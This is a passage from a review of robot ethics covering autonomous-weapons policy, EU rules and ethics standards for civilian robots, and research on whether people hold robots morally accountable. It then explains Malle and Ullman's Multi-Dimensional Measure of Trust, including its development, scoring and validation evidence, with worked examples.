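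The directive also requires realistic testing, and retesting if machine learning changes how the weapon operates. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator. Arkin's governor also holds fire when a condition isn't met, but its condition is a moral rule rather than the commander's intention. An army could use a governor to help meet the directive but isn't required to.

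The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need, though Congress must then be notified. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, mines and cyber capabilities, so it does not cover a military care robot.

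The central phrase is vague. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that "appropriate" has no agreed definition and that American diplomats described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. He gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one and break the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. This case is much more ordinary than Sparrow's fully autonomous weapon, but it may still create a responsibility gap.

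The policy is also easier to change than a law. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive, and Tan described a 90-day review that was still under way in July. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House promised that military AI would be "robust, steerable, controllable" and that lines of accountability would remain clear. However, in a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about any rapid revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

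Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference on November 21, 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block negotiations. Instead, a group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and countries will then decide whether to make it binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

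Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Most of the participating governments replied that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. Both claims can be true, because a state that uses an autonomous weapon must still distinguish civilians from fighters, but the law does not specify how much of that work a person must do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants new rules to settle this. Three days before the conference ended, it called on states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase as open to interpretation as the American one.

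The United States and China also discussed human control that month, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America pointed out that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The agreement therefore has political value at most, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a campaign.

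### Civilian robots

European law is more specific about civilian robots. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027, requires manufacturers to keep a self-learning machine within its defined task and area of movement. Where relevant, they must also design autonomous machines to respond to people appropriately, in words or gestures, and to tell operators what the machines will do and why. This is close to what Malle and Scheutz call moral communication. But the rule is one of the ergonomics requirements, which are meant to reduce discomfort and stress, and a robot could satisfy it with a statement as simple as "I am turning left to avoid you."

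The EU's AI Act forbids certain uses of AI, including exploiting people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The reminder robot that told an elderly woman "You don't love me anymore" would probably not meet that threshold with one remark, but a robot that used such remarks to sell her things might. For high-risk systems, the Act requires risk management and a design that lets people oversee the system and stop it. As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to AI safety components in products such as machinery from August 2027, but the European Commission later proposed a further delay.

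Two voluntary standards deal with ethics more directly. BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution first published in 2016, extends ordinary risk assessment to "ethical hazards" such as deception, loss of privacy and addiction to a robot. A designer identifies each hazard, estimates the risk and finds a way to reduce it. For the reminder robot, the designer might delete the remark about love. Under the standard, humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, which fits Johnson's view.

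IEEE 7000, an engineering standard from 2021, describes a process for turning people's values into technical requirements. The organisation using the standard asks the people the system will affect what matters to them, with questions based on consequences, duties and virtues. It then ranks the answers, derives requirements from them and records the value behind each requirement. If patients care about privacy, for example, one requirement might be that the robot tells them whenever a relative is watching through its camera. The process could even lead a company to build a robot that weighs duties as the Andersons' does, if that is what its users need.

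Both standards are voluntary unless a buyer or regulator requires them in a contract or rule. A company that follows IEEE 7000 can still rank the values badly, but its records would show who chose the ranking and why, which would help anyone investigating a fatal dose.

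## Why do ethical robots call for a measure of moral trust?

A company that follows IEEE 7000 can document which values it meant to build into a care robot, but its records won't reveal whether patients trust the robot to act on them. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who had worked together at Brown University, addressed this problem in 2021 in "A Multidimensional Conception and Measure of Human-Robot Trust", the first chapter of the book *Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. Their argument has four premises:

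1. Researchers increasingly design robots to respect moral norms.
2. People judge what robots do in moral terms.
3. Trust includes expectations about how morally the other party will behave.
4. Existing questionnaires about trust in machines barely ask about those expectations.

They conclude that nobody can fully evaluate whether ethical design has succeeded without measuring moral trust.

The chapter cites Arkin, Wallach and Allen, and Malle and Scheutz as evidence of growing ethical requirements for robots. Those works show that researchers wanted robots to meet moral norms, but not that many robots did. In 2021, nearly all the systems were prototypes, simulations or designs on paper. The premise is more plausible now that Google writes constitutions for robots and tests whether its robot models refuse dangerous instructions.

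Suppose a hospital compares two robots that remind patients to take their medicine. Both are punctual and never confuse two drugs. One tells the patient whenever a relative is watching through its camera, and the other conceals this. Both robots should get the same score on a questionnaire that covers only reliability and skill, even if patients who know about the camera trust the second robot much less.

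The conclusion also depends on the assumption that ethical design is partly meant to earn people's trust. Ethicists can check a robot's decisions directly, as five did for the Andersons' GenEth, without asking any patient about trust. People could also distrust a robot that behaves well or trust one that behaves badly, so a measure of moral trust can't replace tests of behaviour. But trust affects what a robot can achieve, because a patient who doubts that it will keep a secret may not admit that she has stopped taking her pills. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, whom the chapter also cites, argued in 2018 that trust has a key role in human society and that morality and ethics encourage it.

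### Performance trust and moral trust

The chapter defines trust as a relation between two people in which one "accepts vulnerability" because they expect the other's future actions to show some mix of performance (ability and reliability) and morality (honesty, integrity and benevolence). HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) reproduces this definition.

A trust fall shows how the parts of the definition fit together. One person falls backwards, and a partner behind them has promised to catch them. The person falling is vulnerable because they can't see the partner and could hit their head on the floor. They expect the partner to be strong and quick enough, which is a matter of performance, and to have meant the promise and not step aside for a laugh, which is a matter of morality.

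Either expectation can fail without the other. A weak friend may try hard and still drop them, while a strong one may let them fall on purpose. Although the injury is the same, someone dropped through weakness should find a stronger partner for this exercise, but someone dropped on purpose should probably be careful about relying on that friend for anything.

Performance trust is confidence that an agent can do a task and will do it reliably. Moral trust is confidence that the agent will do what is right and will not exploit one's vulnerability. Research on automation focused on performance because it typically studied operators deciding whether to rely on an automatic system. Research on trust between people had long included morality. For example, an influential 1995 model of trust in organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman based trustworthiness on ability, benevolence and integrity.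 Malle and Ullman combined the two traditions because a social robot is a machine that works in situations where people normally depend on one another.

Their definition uses "and/or", so trust based on performance alone still counts. The third premise is therefore best read as a claim that trust *can* include moral expectations, to an extent that depends on the robot's job. A patient probably has many more moral expectations of a robot that washes her than of one that vacuums the corridor.

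Some evidence suggests that people distinguish performance trust from moral trust. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle had 798 participants read about robots whose behaviour changed for the better or worse, and the ratings fitted this division. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* applies the same division to AI agents in general and expresses it as two questions, "Does it work?" and "Is it good?"

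Carelessness is harder to classify as a failure of capability or of morality. If the partner in a trust fall misses because he was looking at his phone, most people would blame him, even though he was able to catch the person and meant no harm. Malle and Ullman's questionnaire lists "meticulous" as a sign of capability, but taking care can also be a moral duty. A patient whose robot gives her the wrong pill may not know whether it could not read the label or did not check it, so a single mistake could reduce both her trust in its capability and her moral trust in it.

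### Do people hold a robot accountable?

The second premise is the easiest to test, and in one of the best-known tests a robot wrongly denied people a prize. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 40 undergraduates each spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid called Robovie. They did not know that a hidden person was controlling it. Robovie shook hands, talked about bonsai trees, and politely disagreed with an experimenter about where the trees came from.

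Robovie then kept score in a game. A student who found seven items within two minutes would win $20, and the researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to succeed. Robovie always announced that the student had found only five. If the student protested, the robot insisted that it was right. The researchers then interviewed each student for 50 minutes. According to their *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013), they also asked about a human who did the same thing and a vending machine that failed to give change.

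Sixty-five percent of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than a human but more accountable than the vending machine. Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that half thought Robovie was conscious, but only about 30% thought it had emotions. At least a third of the students must therefore have held it accountable without believing it had emotions. This fits Malle and Scheutz's view that people will judge a robot morally without first deciding whether it has a mind like theirs.

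The study is valuable because people lost something they had earned and faced the robot that took it. But it had only 40 participants, so the 65% result is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about half to four fifths of similar students. "Some degree" of accountability could be very little, and a third of the students attributed none. Robovie also conversed better than any robot of the time could have on its own, though this matters less now that language models can talk fluently.

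### Blame for sacrificing one to save four

Other researchers have tested the premise with written stories, which let them compare a robot with a human in the same situation. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues used a version of the trolley problem set in a coal mine. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. A character inspecting the switches can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill a miner working there. For some participants this character was a repairman, and for others an advanced repair robot. The ending also varied, with the character either diverting the train or doing nothing.

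Scheutz and Malle report that 71% of participants called the sacrifice permissible in one study and 70% said it was not wrong in another. Participants were more willing to accept it from the robot than from the repairman. They blamed the repairman considerably more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but they blamed the robot almost as much for doing nothing as for acting.

Three further studies by Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found a sharper contrast, in which people blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action. This contrast appeared when a picture showed a mechanical robot and disappeared when the picture showed a humanoid, so changing the robot's appearance was enough to change the standard that people applied to it.

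Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated the experiment in Japan, partly because nearly all the earlier participants had been American. They analysed answers from 503 people, who said whether diverting the train was permissible, used a slider to rate how much blame the repairman or robot deserved, and explained both answers. The researchers used a keyword program, checked by two of them, to find explanations in which people refused to treat the robot as a target of moral judgment. Typical reasons were that it was just a robot or that its designers were to blame.

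Of the 240 people who read about the robot, 39 (16.3%) refused. In three earlier American studies with 516 people, an average of 32% refused. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted a lower figure in Japan because of the common view that the Japanese see robots as helpful and similar to humans. Across two experiments, people in both countries blamed a robot more than a human for failing to act.

Between two thirds and five sixths of participants accepted a robot as something they could blame. Given these refusals, the result supports the second premise of Malle and Ullman's argument for most people but not for everyone. The explanations make this more convincing than the slider alone would, since people often answer a question simply because it is on a survey.

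### Where the experiments disagree

Researchers do not agree on whether people judge robots by different standards. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites a study by Komatsu in which it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a robot. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found in three studies that people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and that the difference was about the same for machines as for humans. In contrast, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a set of more than 80 randomised experiments in which people judged machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

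The wording of the stories may explain some of the disagreement. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* compared stories with and without descriptions of what the agent was thinking. With the descriptions, people held a human more responsible for bad results than for good ones. After the researchers removed the descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, people held both humans and robots more responsible for good results than for bad ones. A story in which a robot "recognises" a danger and "decides" to act, like the one about the mine, may therefore encourage readers to judge the robot as they would a person.

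Most of this disagreement does not affect the second premise, which requires only that people judge robots morally, and all these experiments found that many do. The disagreement matters more to designers, because if people do expect a robot to intervene where they would excuse a human for holding back, a robot that copied a cautious nurse might lose their trust. Stories about runaway trains are not enough to show that this happens on a hospital ward, but a measure of moral trust could help researchers find out whether it does.

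Meier and colleagues also found that the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whether it was a human or a machine. If the same is true of a robot and its manufacturer, the finding supports the worry that people will blame a robot and overlook its makers.

### Aversion to machines that make moral decisions

Judging a robot after it acts is different from wanting it to make the decision. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) examined whether people want machines to make such decisions, using nine studies. In most of them, participants read about a human or a machine that made a decision affecting someone's life. They rated how far they agreed that it was appropriate for the human or machine to make the decision, that it should be the one to decide, and that it should be forbidden from deciding (scored in reverse). The table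 gives the average ratings from five of the studies, each with more than 200 people, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life and death on the road | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

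People preferred the human every time, even when the machine's decision cured the child. The successful machine scored about the same as the doctor whose patient died. This comparison is rough, because only the study with the bad outcome described the doctor as compassionate and the machine as lacking compassion.

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. When a machine had an expressive voice and described its own emotions, people rated it as more able to feel but were not significantly more willing to let it decide (2.43, against 2.29 for a machine with a flat voice). This result suggests that making a care robot sound caring is unlikely to win moral trust.

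Limiting the machine to giving advice worked better. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 4 chose the machine, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the machine.

The studies of expertise bear most directly on the difference between performance and moral trust. When the doctor and the machine both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of people chose the machine. When the machine's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% did. Performance clearly matters to people when they can compare it, but more than a quarter still chose the doctor, giving up 20 percentage points of success, so they evidently wanted something besides performance from whoever made the decision.

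In another version, each person rated only the doctor or only the machine, and the higher success rate made no significant difference to the ratings of either. People may have paid little attention to the rate when they had nothing to compare it with, so this result doesn't prove that skill can't overcome moral distrust.

Bigman and Gray studied only life-and-death decisions and recruited participants online from the United States and Canada. They did not test non-moral decisions, and acknowledge that people might be averse to machines making those too. Someone who says that a machine should not decide about surgery may also be criticising the hospital that put it in charge. The studies are therefore weaker evidence than the experiments on blame that people judge machines morally. They are better evidence that people want more than good results, which is a reason to ask what else they expect.

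### What the older questionnaires ask

Malle and Ullman's fourth premise is about the questionnaires researchers were already using. Four of the best known differ a good deal in how much they cover morality. In the table, an item counts as moral if it covers honesty, integrity or intentions towards people.

| Questionnaire | Length | Clearly moral items |
|---|---|---|
| Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) | 12 items | 4: deception, underhanded behaviour, suspicious intent, integrity |
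| Madsen and Gregor (2000) | 25 items | None |
| Yagoda and Gillan (2012) | Items in five groups | No group concerns morality |
| Schaefer (2013), full version | 40 items | 1: telling the truth |
| Schaefer (2013), short version | 14 items | None |

Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire fits the premise best. They designed it for computer systems that advise people on decisions, and its five parts cover the system's reliability, technical competence and understandability, and the user's faith in its advice and personal attachment to it. Even "faith" means believing advice without being able to check it. A user could give full marks to a system that secretly recommended whatever its manufacturer wanted to sell.

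Yagoda and Gillan wrote their trust scale for robots. Its groups of questions cover the make-up of the human-robot team, how the team works, the context, the task and the system. These questions suit a search robot in a collapsed building, but a patient would have no obvious place to report that a robot had lied to her.

Schaefer's 40-item questionnaire asks what percentage of the time a robot will do various things. Telling the truth is one moral item, and a generous count could add five more: protecting people, warning them of risks, communicating openly, being responsible and keeping classified information secure. The short version of the questionnaire leaves out all six.

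The short version of the questionnaire keeps two items that could count against an ethical robot, on how often it will follow directions and how often it will perform exactly as instructed. The robot that Briggs and Scheutz built refuses commands that would break a norm. If it refused a visitor's order to give a patient extra morphine, an honest respondent might have to lower its score on both items, and the questionnaire would then record a loss of trust because the robot had done the right thing.

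A third of the items in Jian and colleagues' questionnaire, one of the most widely used on trust in automation, are moral. Malle and Ullman's premise that older scales barely cover morality is therefore too strong if it includes this one. The questionnaire's wording came from studies in which people rated how closely words were related to trust and distrust, both between people and towards machines, which probably explains why it includes terms such as "underhanded".

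A weaker premise would be enough for the argument, because Jian's questionnaire usually produces either one overall score or separate scores for trust and distrust. Neither method separates morality from performance. Suppose a patient answers on its seven-point scale, with the negative items reversed so that a high number always means more trust. She catches her robot lying and lowers her rating by 3 points on each of the four moral items. Another patient's robot becomes clumsy, and he lowers his rating by 1.5 points on each of the other eight:

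- after the lie: 4 × 3 / 12 = 1 point lower on average
- after the clumsiness: 8 × 1.5 / 12 = 1 point lower on average

The hospital would see the same loss of trust in both cases, so it would not know whether to change the robot's rules or repair its arm. Researchers could look at the items one by one, but "integrity" would still be ambiguous, since engineers also use the word for a system that is intact and uncorrupted. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes how Malle and Ullman developed their own questionnaire, the MDMT, which scores the two kinds of trust separately.

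### Is it really the robot that people trust?

Some philosophers would reject the project because they think machines are not the kind of thing a person can trust. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from reliance because only trust can be betrayed. Her example was Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could use them as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Similarly, a patient may rely on a robot to bring her pills, but the robot does not betray her if it breaks down.

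The feeling of betrayal may belong with the people behind the robot rather than the robot itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raised the possibility that people who seem to trust a robot are really trusting its designers. If so, it makes no sense to ask whether the robot is "sincere".

Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, asked people whether the items in several trust questionnaires applied to robots at all. After reading about a non-humanoid robot that helped in a fire evacuation, many marked items such as "this robot is principled" as not applicable. The number of "not applicable" answers changed when the researchers instead described a humanoid playing a game, even for items that people had said did not apply to robots in general. People's views of what a robot can be trusted for evidently depend on which robot they have in mind.

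Malle and Ullman can reply that trust, as they define it, depends on what the vulnerable person expects. A patient may expect her robot to be honest, tell it things she would otherwise keep private, and feel betrayed when it repeats them. This can happen even if philosophers are right that the robot was never capable of honesty. A questionnaire can measure her belief about the robot without settling whether the belief is justified. The MDMT also lets people answer that an item does not fit the robot, so those who agree with Baier do not have to rate the robot on that item.

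This is a good defence of measuring moral trust, but it does not show that moral trust in a robot makes sense. The chapter's definition describes a relation between two people, so extending it to robots assumes part of what the objectors deny. Even with this defence, if the objectors are right that moral trust in robots is always a mistake, a high score should worry a hospital, because its patients have misunderstood what is looking after them.

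The suggestion that people are actually trusting the makers is easier to test. If people trusted only the makers, they should give two robots from the same company the same moral ratings, however differently the robots behaved. The experiments on blame already count against this, since most participants blamed the robot itself and only a minority blamed its designers instead. But people can also judge both the robot and its maker. A patient might trust her robot not to gossip with her son and still distrust the company that stores its recordings. A questionnaire about the robot alone would miss that distrust, so the hospital should ask about the company too.

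## How is moral trust in a robot measured?

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is a list of words and short phrases such as "skilled" and "has integrity". A person rates how well each one describes a robot, and the ratings produce separate scores for performance trust and moral trust. In their 2023 paper, Malle and Ullman say they decided to develop it in 2017 because existing questionnaires were too long, were borrowed from research on people or automation, lacked a theory, or had statistical weaknesses. They wanted a short questionnaire that would work for a person, a robot, an AI program or an animal.

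If a hospital only wants to know whether patients trust a robot to carry a tray, it can ask them that one question. But a robot that looks after someone at home will do many things that nobody can list beforehand. Malle and Ullman therefore ask about qualities that would affect whatever the robot does, such as its skill or honesty.

### From 62 words to four groups

Malle and Ullman collected 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness from research papers and a thesaurus, and expected them to form two groups. Participants placed each one on a scale between "capacity trust" (trust that an agent can complete a task) and "personal trust" (trust that it will not put you at risk).

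Malle and Ullman then used principal component analysis, a method that finds sets of items whose ratings rise and fall together. They had expected two sets, but the analysis suggested four, which they named Capable, Reliable, Ethical and Sincere.

To check this result, Malle and Ullman asked participants to sort 32 trust words, along with five words unrelated to trust, into five bins. Four bins were for types of person (reliable, capable, sincere and ethical), and the fifth was for words that fitted none of them. People mostly put the words where the earlier ratings predicted. For the top words in each bin, between 51% and 88% of people chose that bin, compared with about 20% if they had sorted at random. But Malle and Ullman had labelled the bins themselves, so the study could not show whether people would have come up with the same groups on their own.

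### Adding benevolence

Research on trust between people suggested a fifth quality, benevolence. For his dissertation, Ullman therefore gave 92 people 41 terms, including "kind", "looks out for others" and "shows goodwill". They sorted the terms into anywhere from two to six unlabelled groups and then named the groups. Although fewer groups would have been less work, 74% of people used four, five or six. The most common names matched the four earlier qualities and benevolence:

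| Quality | Most common name | People who used it | Other common names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | competent | 29 | capable, skilled |
| Reliable | dependable | 23 | responsible, reliable |
| Ethical | moral | 30 | ethical, loyal |
| Transparent | honest | 28 | candid, authentic |
| Benevolent | caring | 21 | benevolent, kind |

Ullman also counted how often people put each pair of terms in the same group. If 60 people put "kind" with "considerate" and only three put it with "predictable", for example, "kind" is much closer in meaning to "considerate". Four statistical methods all supported five groups. Ullman (2021), in *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust*, arranges the five under two broader factors, performance trust (Reliable and Competent) and moral trust (Ethical, Transparent and Benevolent).

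Ullman had deliberately included words about kindness, so it isn't surprising that people grouped them together. They might also have grouped a dozen words about privacy if the list had included them. The study shows how people organise a given set of words, but not which qualities matter most to someone in a robot's care.

### The items and the scoring

Version 1 of the MDMT has 16 items, according to its instruction sheet, *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019). Version 2, from 2020, has 20 items, and *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2024) lists them all.

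| Kind of trust | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | **Reliable:** reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | **Reliable:** reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | **Capable:** capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | **Competent:** competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | **Ethical:** ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | **Ethical:** ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
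| Moral | **Sincere:** sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | **Transparent:** transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | (none) | **Benevolent:** benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

Version 1 calls performance trust "capacity trust". People rate each item from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very") or choose "Does Not Fit". The sheet recommends showing the items in blocks of four, one from each subscale, to keep similar words apart.

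Researchers score each subscale by averaging its four ratings. They score performance or moral trust by averaging all the ratings in its subscales. They treat "Does Not Fit" as a missing value and average the remaining ratings.

Researchers can use only the subscales that suit the machine. Malle and Ullman suggest that the performance items may be enough for a self-driving car, while a robot that talks to people may need the moral items too. For studies that measure trust repeatedly, they recommend a short form with two items from each subscale, because people who see the same 20 items every time may stop thinking about their answers.

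Other researchers have used a ten-item form, with six moral items and four performance items, for AI models that have no body. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of AI that tells users what they want to hear, uses this form. One moral item, "truthful", is not among the 20 items in version 2, so the study's scores may not be exactly comparable with those from other studies.

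### Scoring the pain-medication robot

Suppose the robot in the pain-medication case spends the night trying to reach the supervisor. Whenever the patient asks for the drug, it explains that it has no permission, and it never gives her any. The next morning she fills in version 2:

| Subscale | Her ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable 6, predictable 6, dependable 5, consistent 7 | 6.0 |
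| Competent | competent 6, skilled 5, capable 6, meticulous 7 | 6.0 |
| Ethical | ethical 3, moral 2, principled 4, has integrity "Does Not Fit" | 3.0 |
| Transparent | transparent 5, genuine 4, sincere 5, candid 6 | 5.0 |
| Benevolent | benevolent 2, kind 1, considerate 3, has goodwill 2 | 2.0 |

The two main scores are:

- performance trust = 48 / 8 = 6.0
- moral trust = 37 / 11 ≈ 3.4

Averaging all 19 ratings would give a single score of 85 / 19 ≈ 4.5. A patient who rated ten items 4 and the other ten 5 would get the same score, although her trust would be moderate in every respect.

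Her ratings on the subscales show that she finds the robot fairly honest but doesn't think it cares about her. The hospital should therefore look at the rule about permission and at how the robot responds to distress before working on clearer explanations. But her ratings don't prove that the robot did anything wrong, since refusing may have been the right decision if the drug was morphine.

Choosing "Does Not Fit" can change a score considerably. If the patient decided that no machine can be kind and chose "Does Not Fit" for all four Benevolent items, her moral trust would rise to 29 / 7 ≈ 4.1, even though she thought no better of what the robot had done. Researchers who compare two robots should therefore report how often people chose "Does Not Fit" and check whether the difference remains on the items that people rated for both robots.

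### Do the items belong together?

If the items in a subscale measure the same thing, people who give one of them a high rating should tend to give the others high ratings too. Researchers usually summarise this with a number called Cronbach's alpha. When the items vary by about the same amount, it is roughly:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. For version 1, Ullman and Malle report an alpha of .92 for both Reliable and Capable, .81 for Ethical and .79 for Sincere. With four items, an alpha of .92 corresponds to an average correlation of about .74, and .79 to about .48. The moral items therefore correlate less strongly with each other than the performance items do, but all four alphas are acceptable. Malle and Ullman report alphas from the .70s to the .90s across both versions.

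Items as similar as "capable", "skilled" and "competent" produce a high alpha fairly easily. A high alpha shows that people answer the items consistently, but not that the items measure trust.

Showing that the subscales measure different things is harder. The correlations between them are often above .50, and principal component analysis usually yields two factors instead of four or five. Malle and Ullman suggest that people may distinguish five qualities in the abstract but only two when they judge a particular robot. They also point out that the method is designed to combine correlated items, so it could miss real differences. This is a fair point, since correlated measures can still be distinct, as height and weight are.

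The wording of the items may also raise every correlation. All 20 are favourable, so someone who simply likes the robot can rate it highly throughout. An older questionnaire, by Jian and colleagues, includes unfavourable items such as deception. Without such items, a rating of 0 for "sincere" could mean that the robot lies or only that it seems incapable of sincerity.

### Changing one quality at a time

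A more direct test is to vary one of the robot's qualities and see which subscale scores change. Ullman and Malle tried this in their 2019 study of gains and losses in trust. They recruited 798 people online and excluded 39 for low-quality answers.

Each person read about a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane, and rated it on version 1. They then read how the robot behaved later and rated it again. Its behaviour had become better or worse in one of four respects. Four settings, four qualities and two directions made 32 conditions, with about 25 people in each. In the airport, where the robot chose suspicious travellers for full-body searches, the changes were:

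| Quality | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Completes its task 10 times out of 10, up from 7 | Completes it 4 times out of 10 |
| Capable | Works by itself | Works only when a supervisor prompts it |
| Ethical | Follows all the airport's procedures, where before it followed most | Disregards the procedures |
| Sincere | Says why it chose a traveller | Does not give the real reason |

The study supports separate scores for performance trust and moral trust, but not for each of the four subscales. News about the robot's reliability did not consistently change the Reliable score much more than the others, as it should have if the subscales measured four separate qualities. Reliable and Capable tended to move together, and so did Ethical and Sincere. An analysis of the changes in people's ratings found two components. One contained all eight performance items and accounted for 35.2%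 of the variation, and the other contained all eight moral items and accounted for 29.4%.

The moral subscales were also less sensitive. Whether the robot got better or worse explained 43% of the variation in how much Reliable scores changed and 39% for Capable, but only 17% each for Ethical and Sincere. A hospital could therefore find it harder to detect a change in moral trust than an equally important change in performance trust.

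The stories may explain some of these results. The changes in capability and sincerity had little effect on any subscale. Working without a prompt shows independence more than skill, and some people may not want a robot to choose whom to search without supervision. Disregarding procedures is a poor example of a purely moral failure, because following them is part of a security officer's job. Ullman and Malle noted how similar the results for the two kinds of trust were, and concluded that the study only partly supported the idea that trust has several dimensions.

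Ullman's dissertation provides better evidence for the five subscales of version 2. In its final study, people received new information about a robot or a person, and each subscale score changed most after the information that matched it. For example, information about kindness changed the Benevolent score more than the other scores. The Benevolent score also changed more after information about kindness than after information about reliability or sincerity. Both comparisons are needed because a score that changed a lot after any positive information would pass the first comparison.

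### Results outside the original studies

Subscale scores don't always change when researchers expect them to. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) compared people's trust in a family healthcare robot that contradicted human memory, varying how transparent and sociable the robot was. None of the five subscales differed significantly between conditions, not even Transparent (p = .748). People who believed the human memory trusted the robot slightly less than those who followed its suggestion, but this difference was not significant either. The changes to the robot may have been too subtle to notice, or the Transparent subscale may not detect this kind of transparency. Its items "genuine", "sincere" and "candid" are about honesty, and a robot can be honest without showing how it reached its conclusion.

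In the study of sycophantic AI, moral trust differed significantly between scenarios (p = .034), while performance trust did not. This is weak evidence that the two scores measure different things, because the researchers checked several results, and a single result of that size could easily be due to chance.

The HRI Scale Database, which grades questionnaires on human-robot interaction against 13 guidelines, rates version 1 at 62%. The 2021 chapter lost marks for not reporting a test of validity, meaning evidence that the questionnaire measures what it is supposed to, and for not explaining how items were removed. The database's page on the newer version, *Multidimensional Measure of Trust - version 2*, gives a rating of only 23%, mostly because the 2023 paper contains little detail. The reviewers note that much of the information is in Ullman's dissertation. The low rating shouldn't discourage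 anyone from using version 2, but a researcher who wants to check how Ullman and Malle developed it will need the dissertation.

Malle and Ullman agree that the MDMT needs more validation. Researchers normally compare a new questionnaire with an established standard, such as a robot behaviour that reliably lowers moral trust by a known amount. Research on human-robot interaction has few such standards, so Malle and Ullman expect to develop them together with the questionnaire. This carries some risk of circularity, since a behaviour might become a standard only because it changed MDMT scores. Checking the scores against what people do would reduce this risk. For example, patients who score high on moral trust in a robot should be more willing to tell it that they have stopped taking their pills.

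### Words that may not fit a machine

In a study by Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, many people thought some questionnaire items didn't apply to robots. If a questionnaire requires a number for every item, these people have to make one up, and the resulting average looks ordinary even though it includes made-up answers. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found that overall trust scores were largely robust to these answers, but warned that researchers could misinterpret them.

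The MDMT's "Does Not Fit" option deals with much of this problem. Malle and Ullman report that people choose it more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items, which suggests that they use it sensibly. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, also describes the option as a strength, because it makes the questionnaire easier to adapt to machines other than robots.

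Patients can choose "Does Not Fit" for different reasons. One may choose it for "candid" because she thinks a machine can't be candid, while another may choose it because the robot has never had anything to hide from her, so she doesn't yet have the evidence to judge. Neither the score nor the number of missing answers distinguishes these reasons, so a researcher would have to ask patients why they chose it.

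A related objection is that describing a robot as "ethical" or "sincere" treats it as a moral agent. The MDMT is only meant to measure what a person believes about a robot, but its wording could influence that belief. After answering the questionnaire, a patient who had thought of her robot as an appliance might start to wonder whether it is kind. Researchers could test this by giving the moral items to only half of a group and then asking everyone whether the robot has feelings or intentions.

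### Whose idea of trust?

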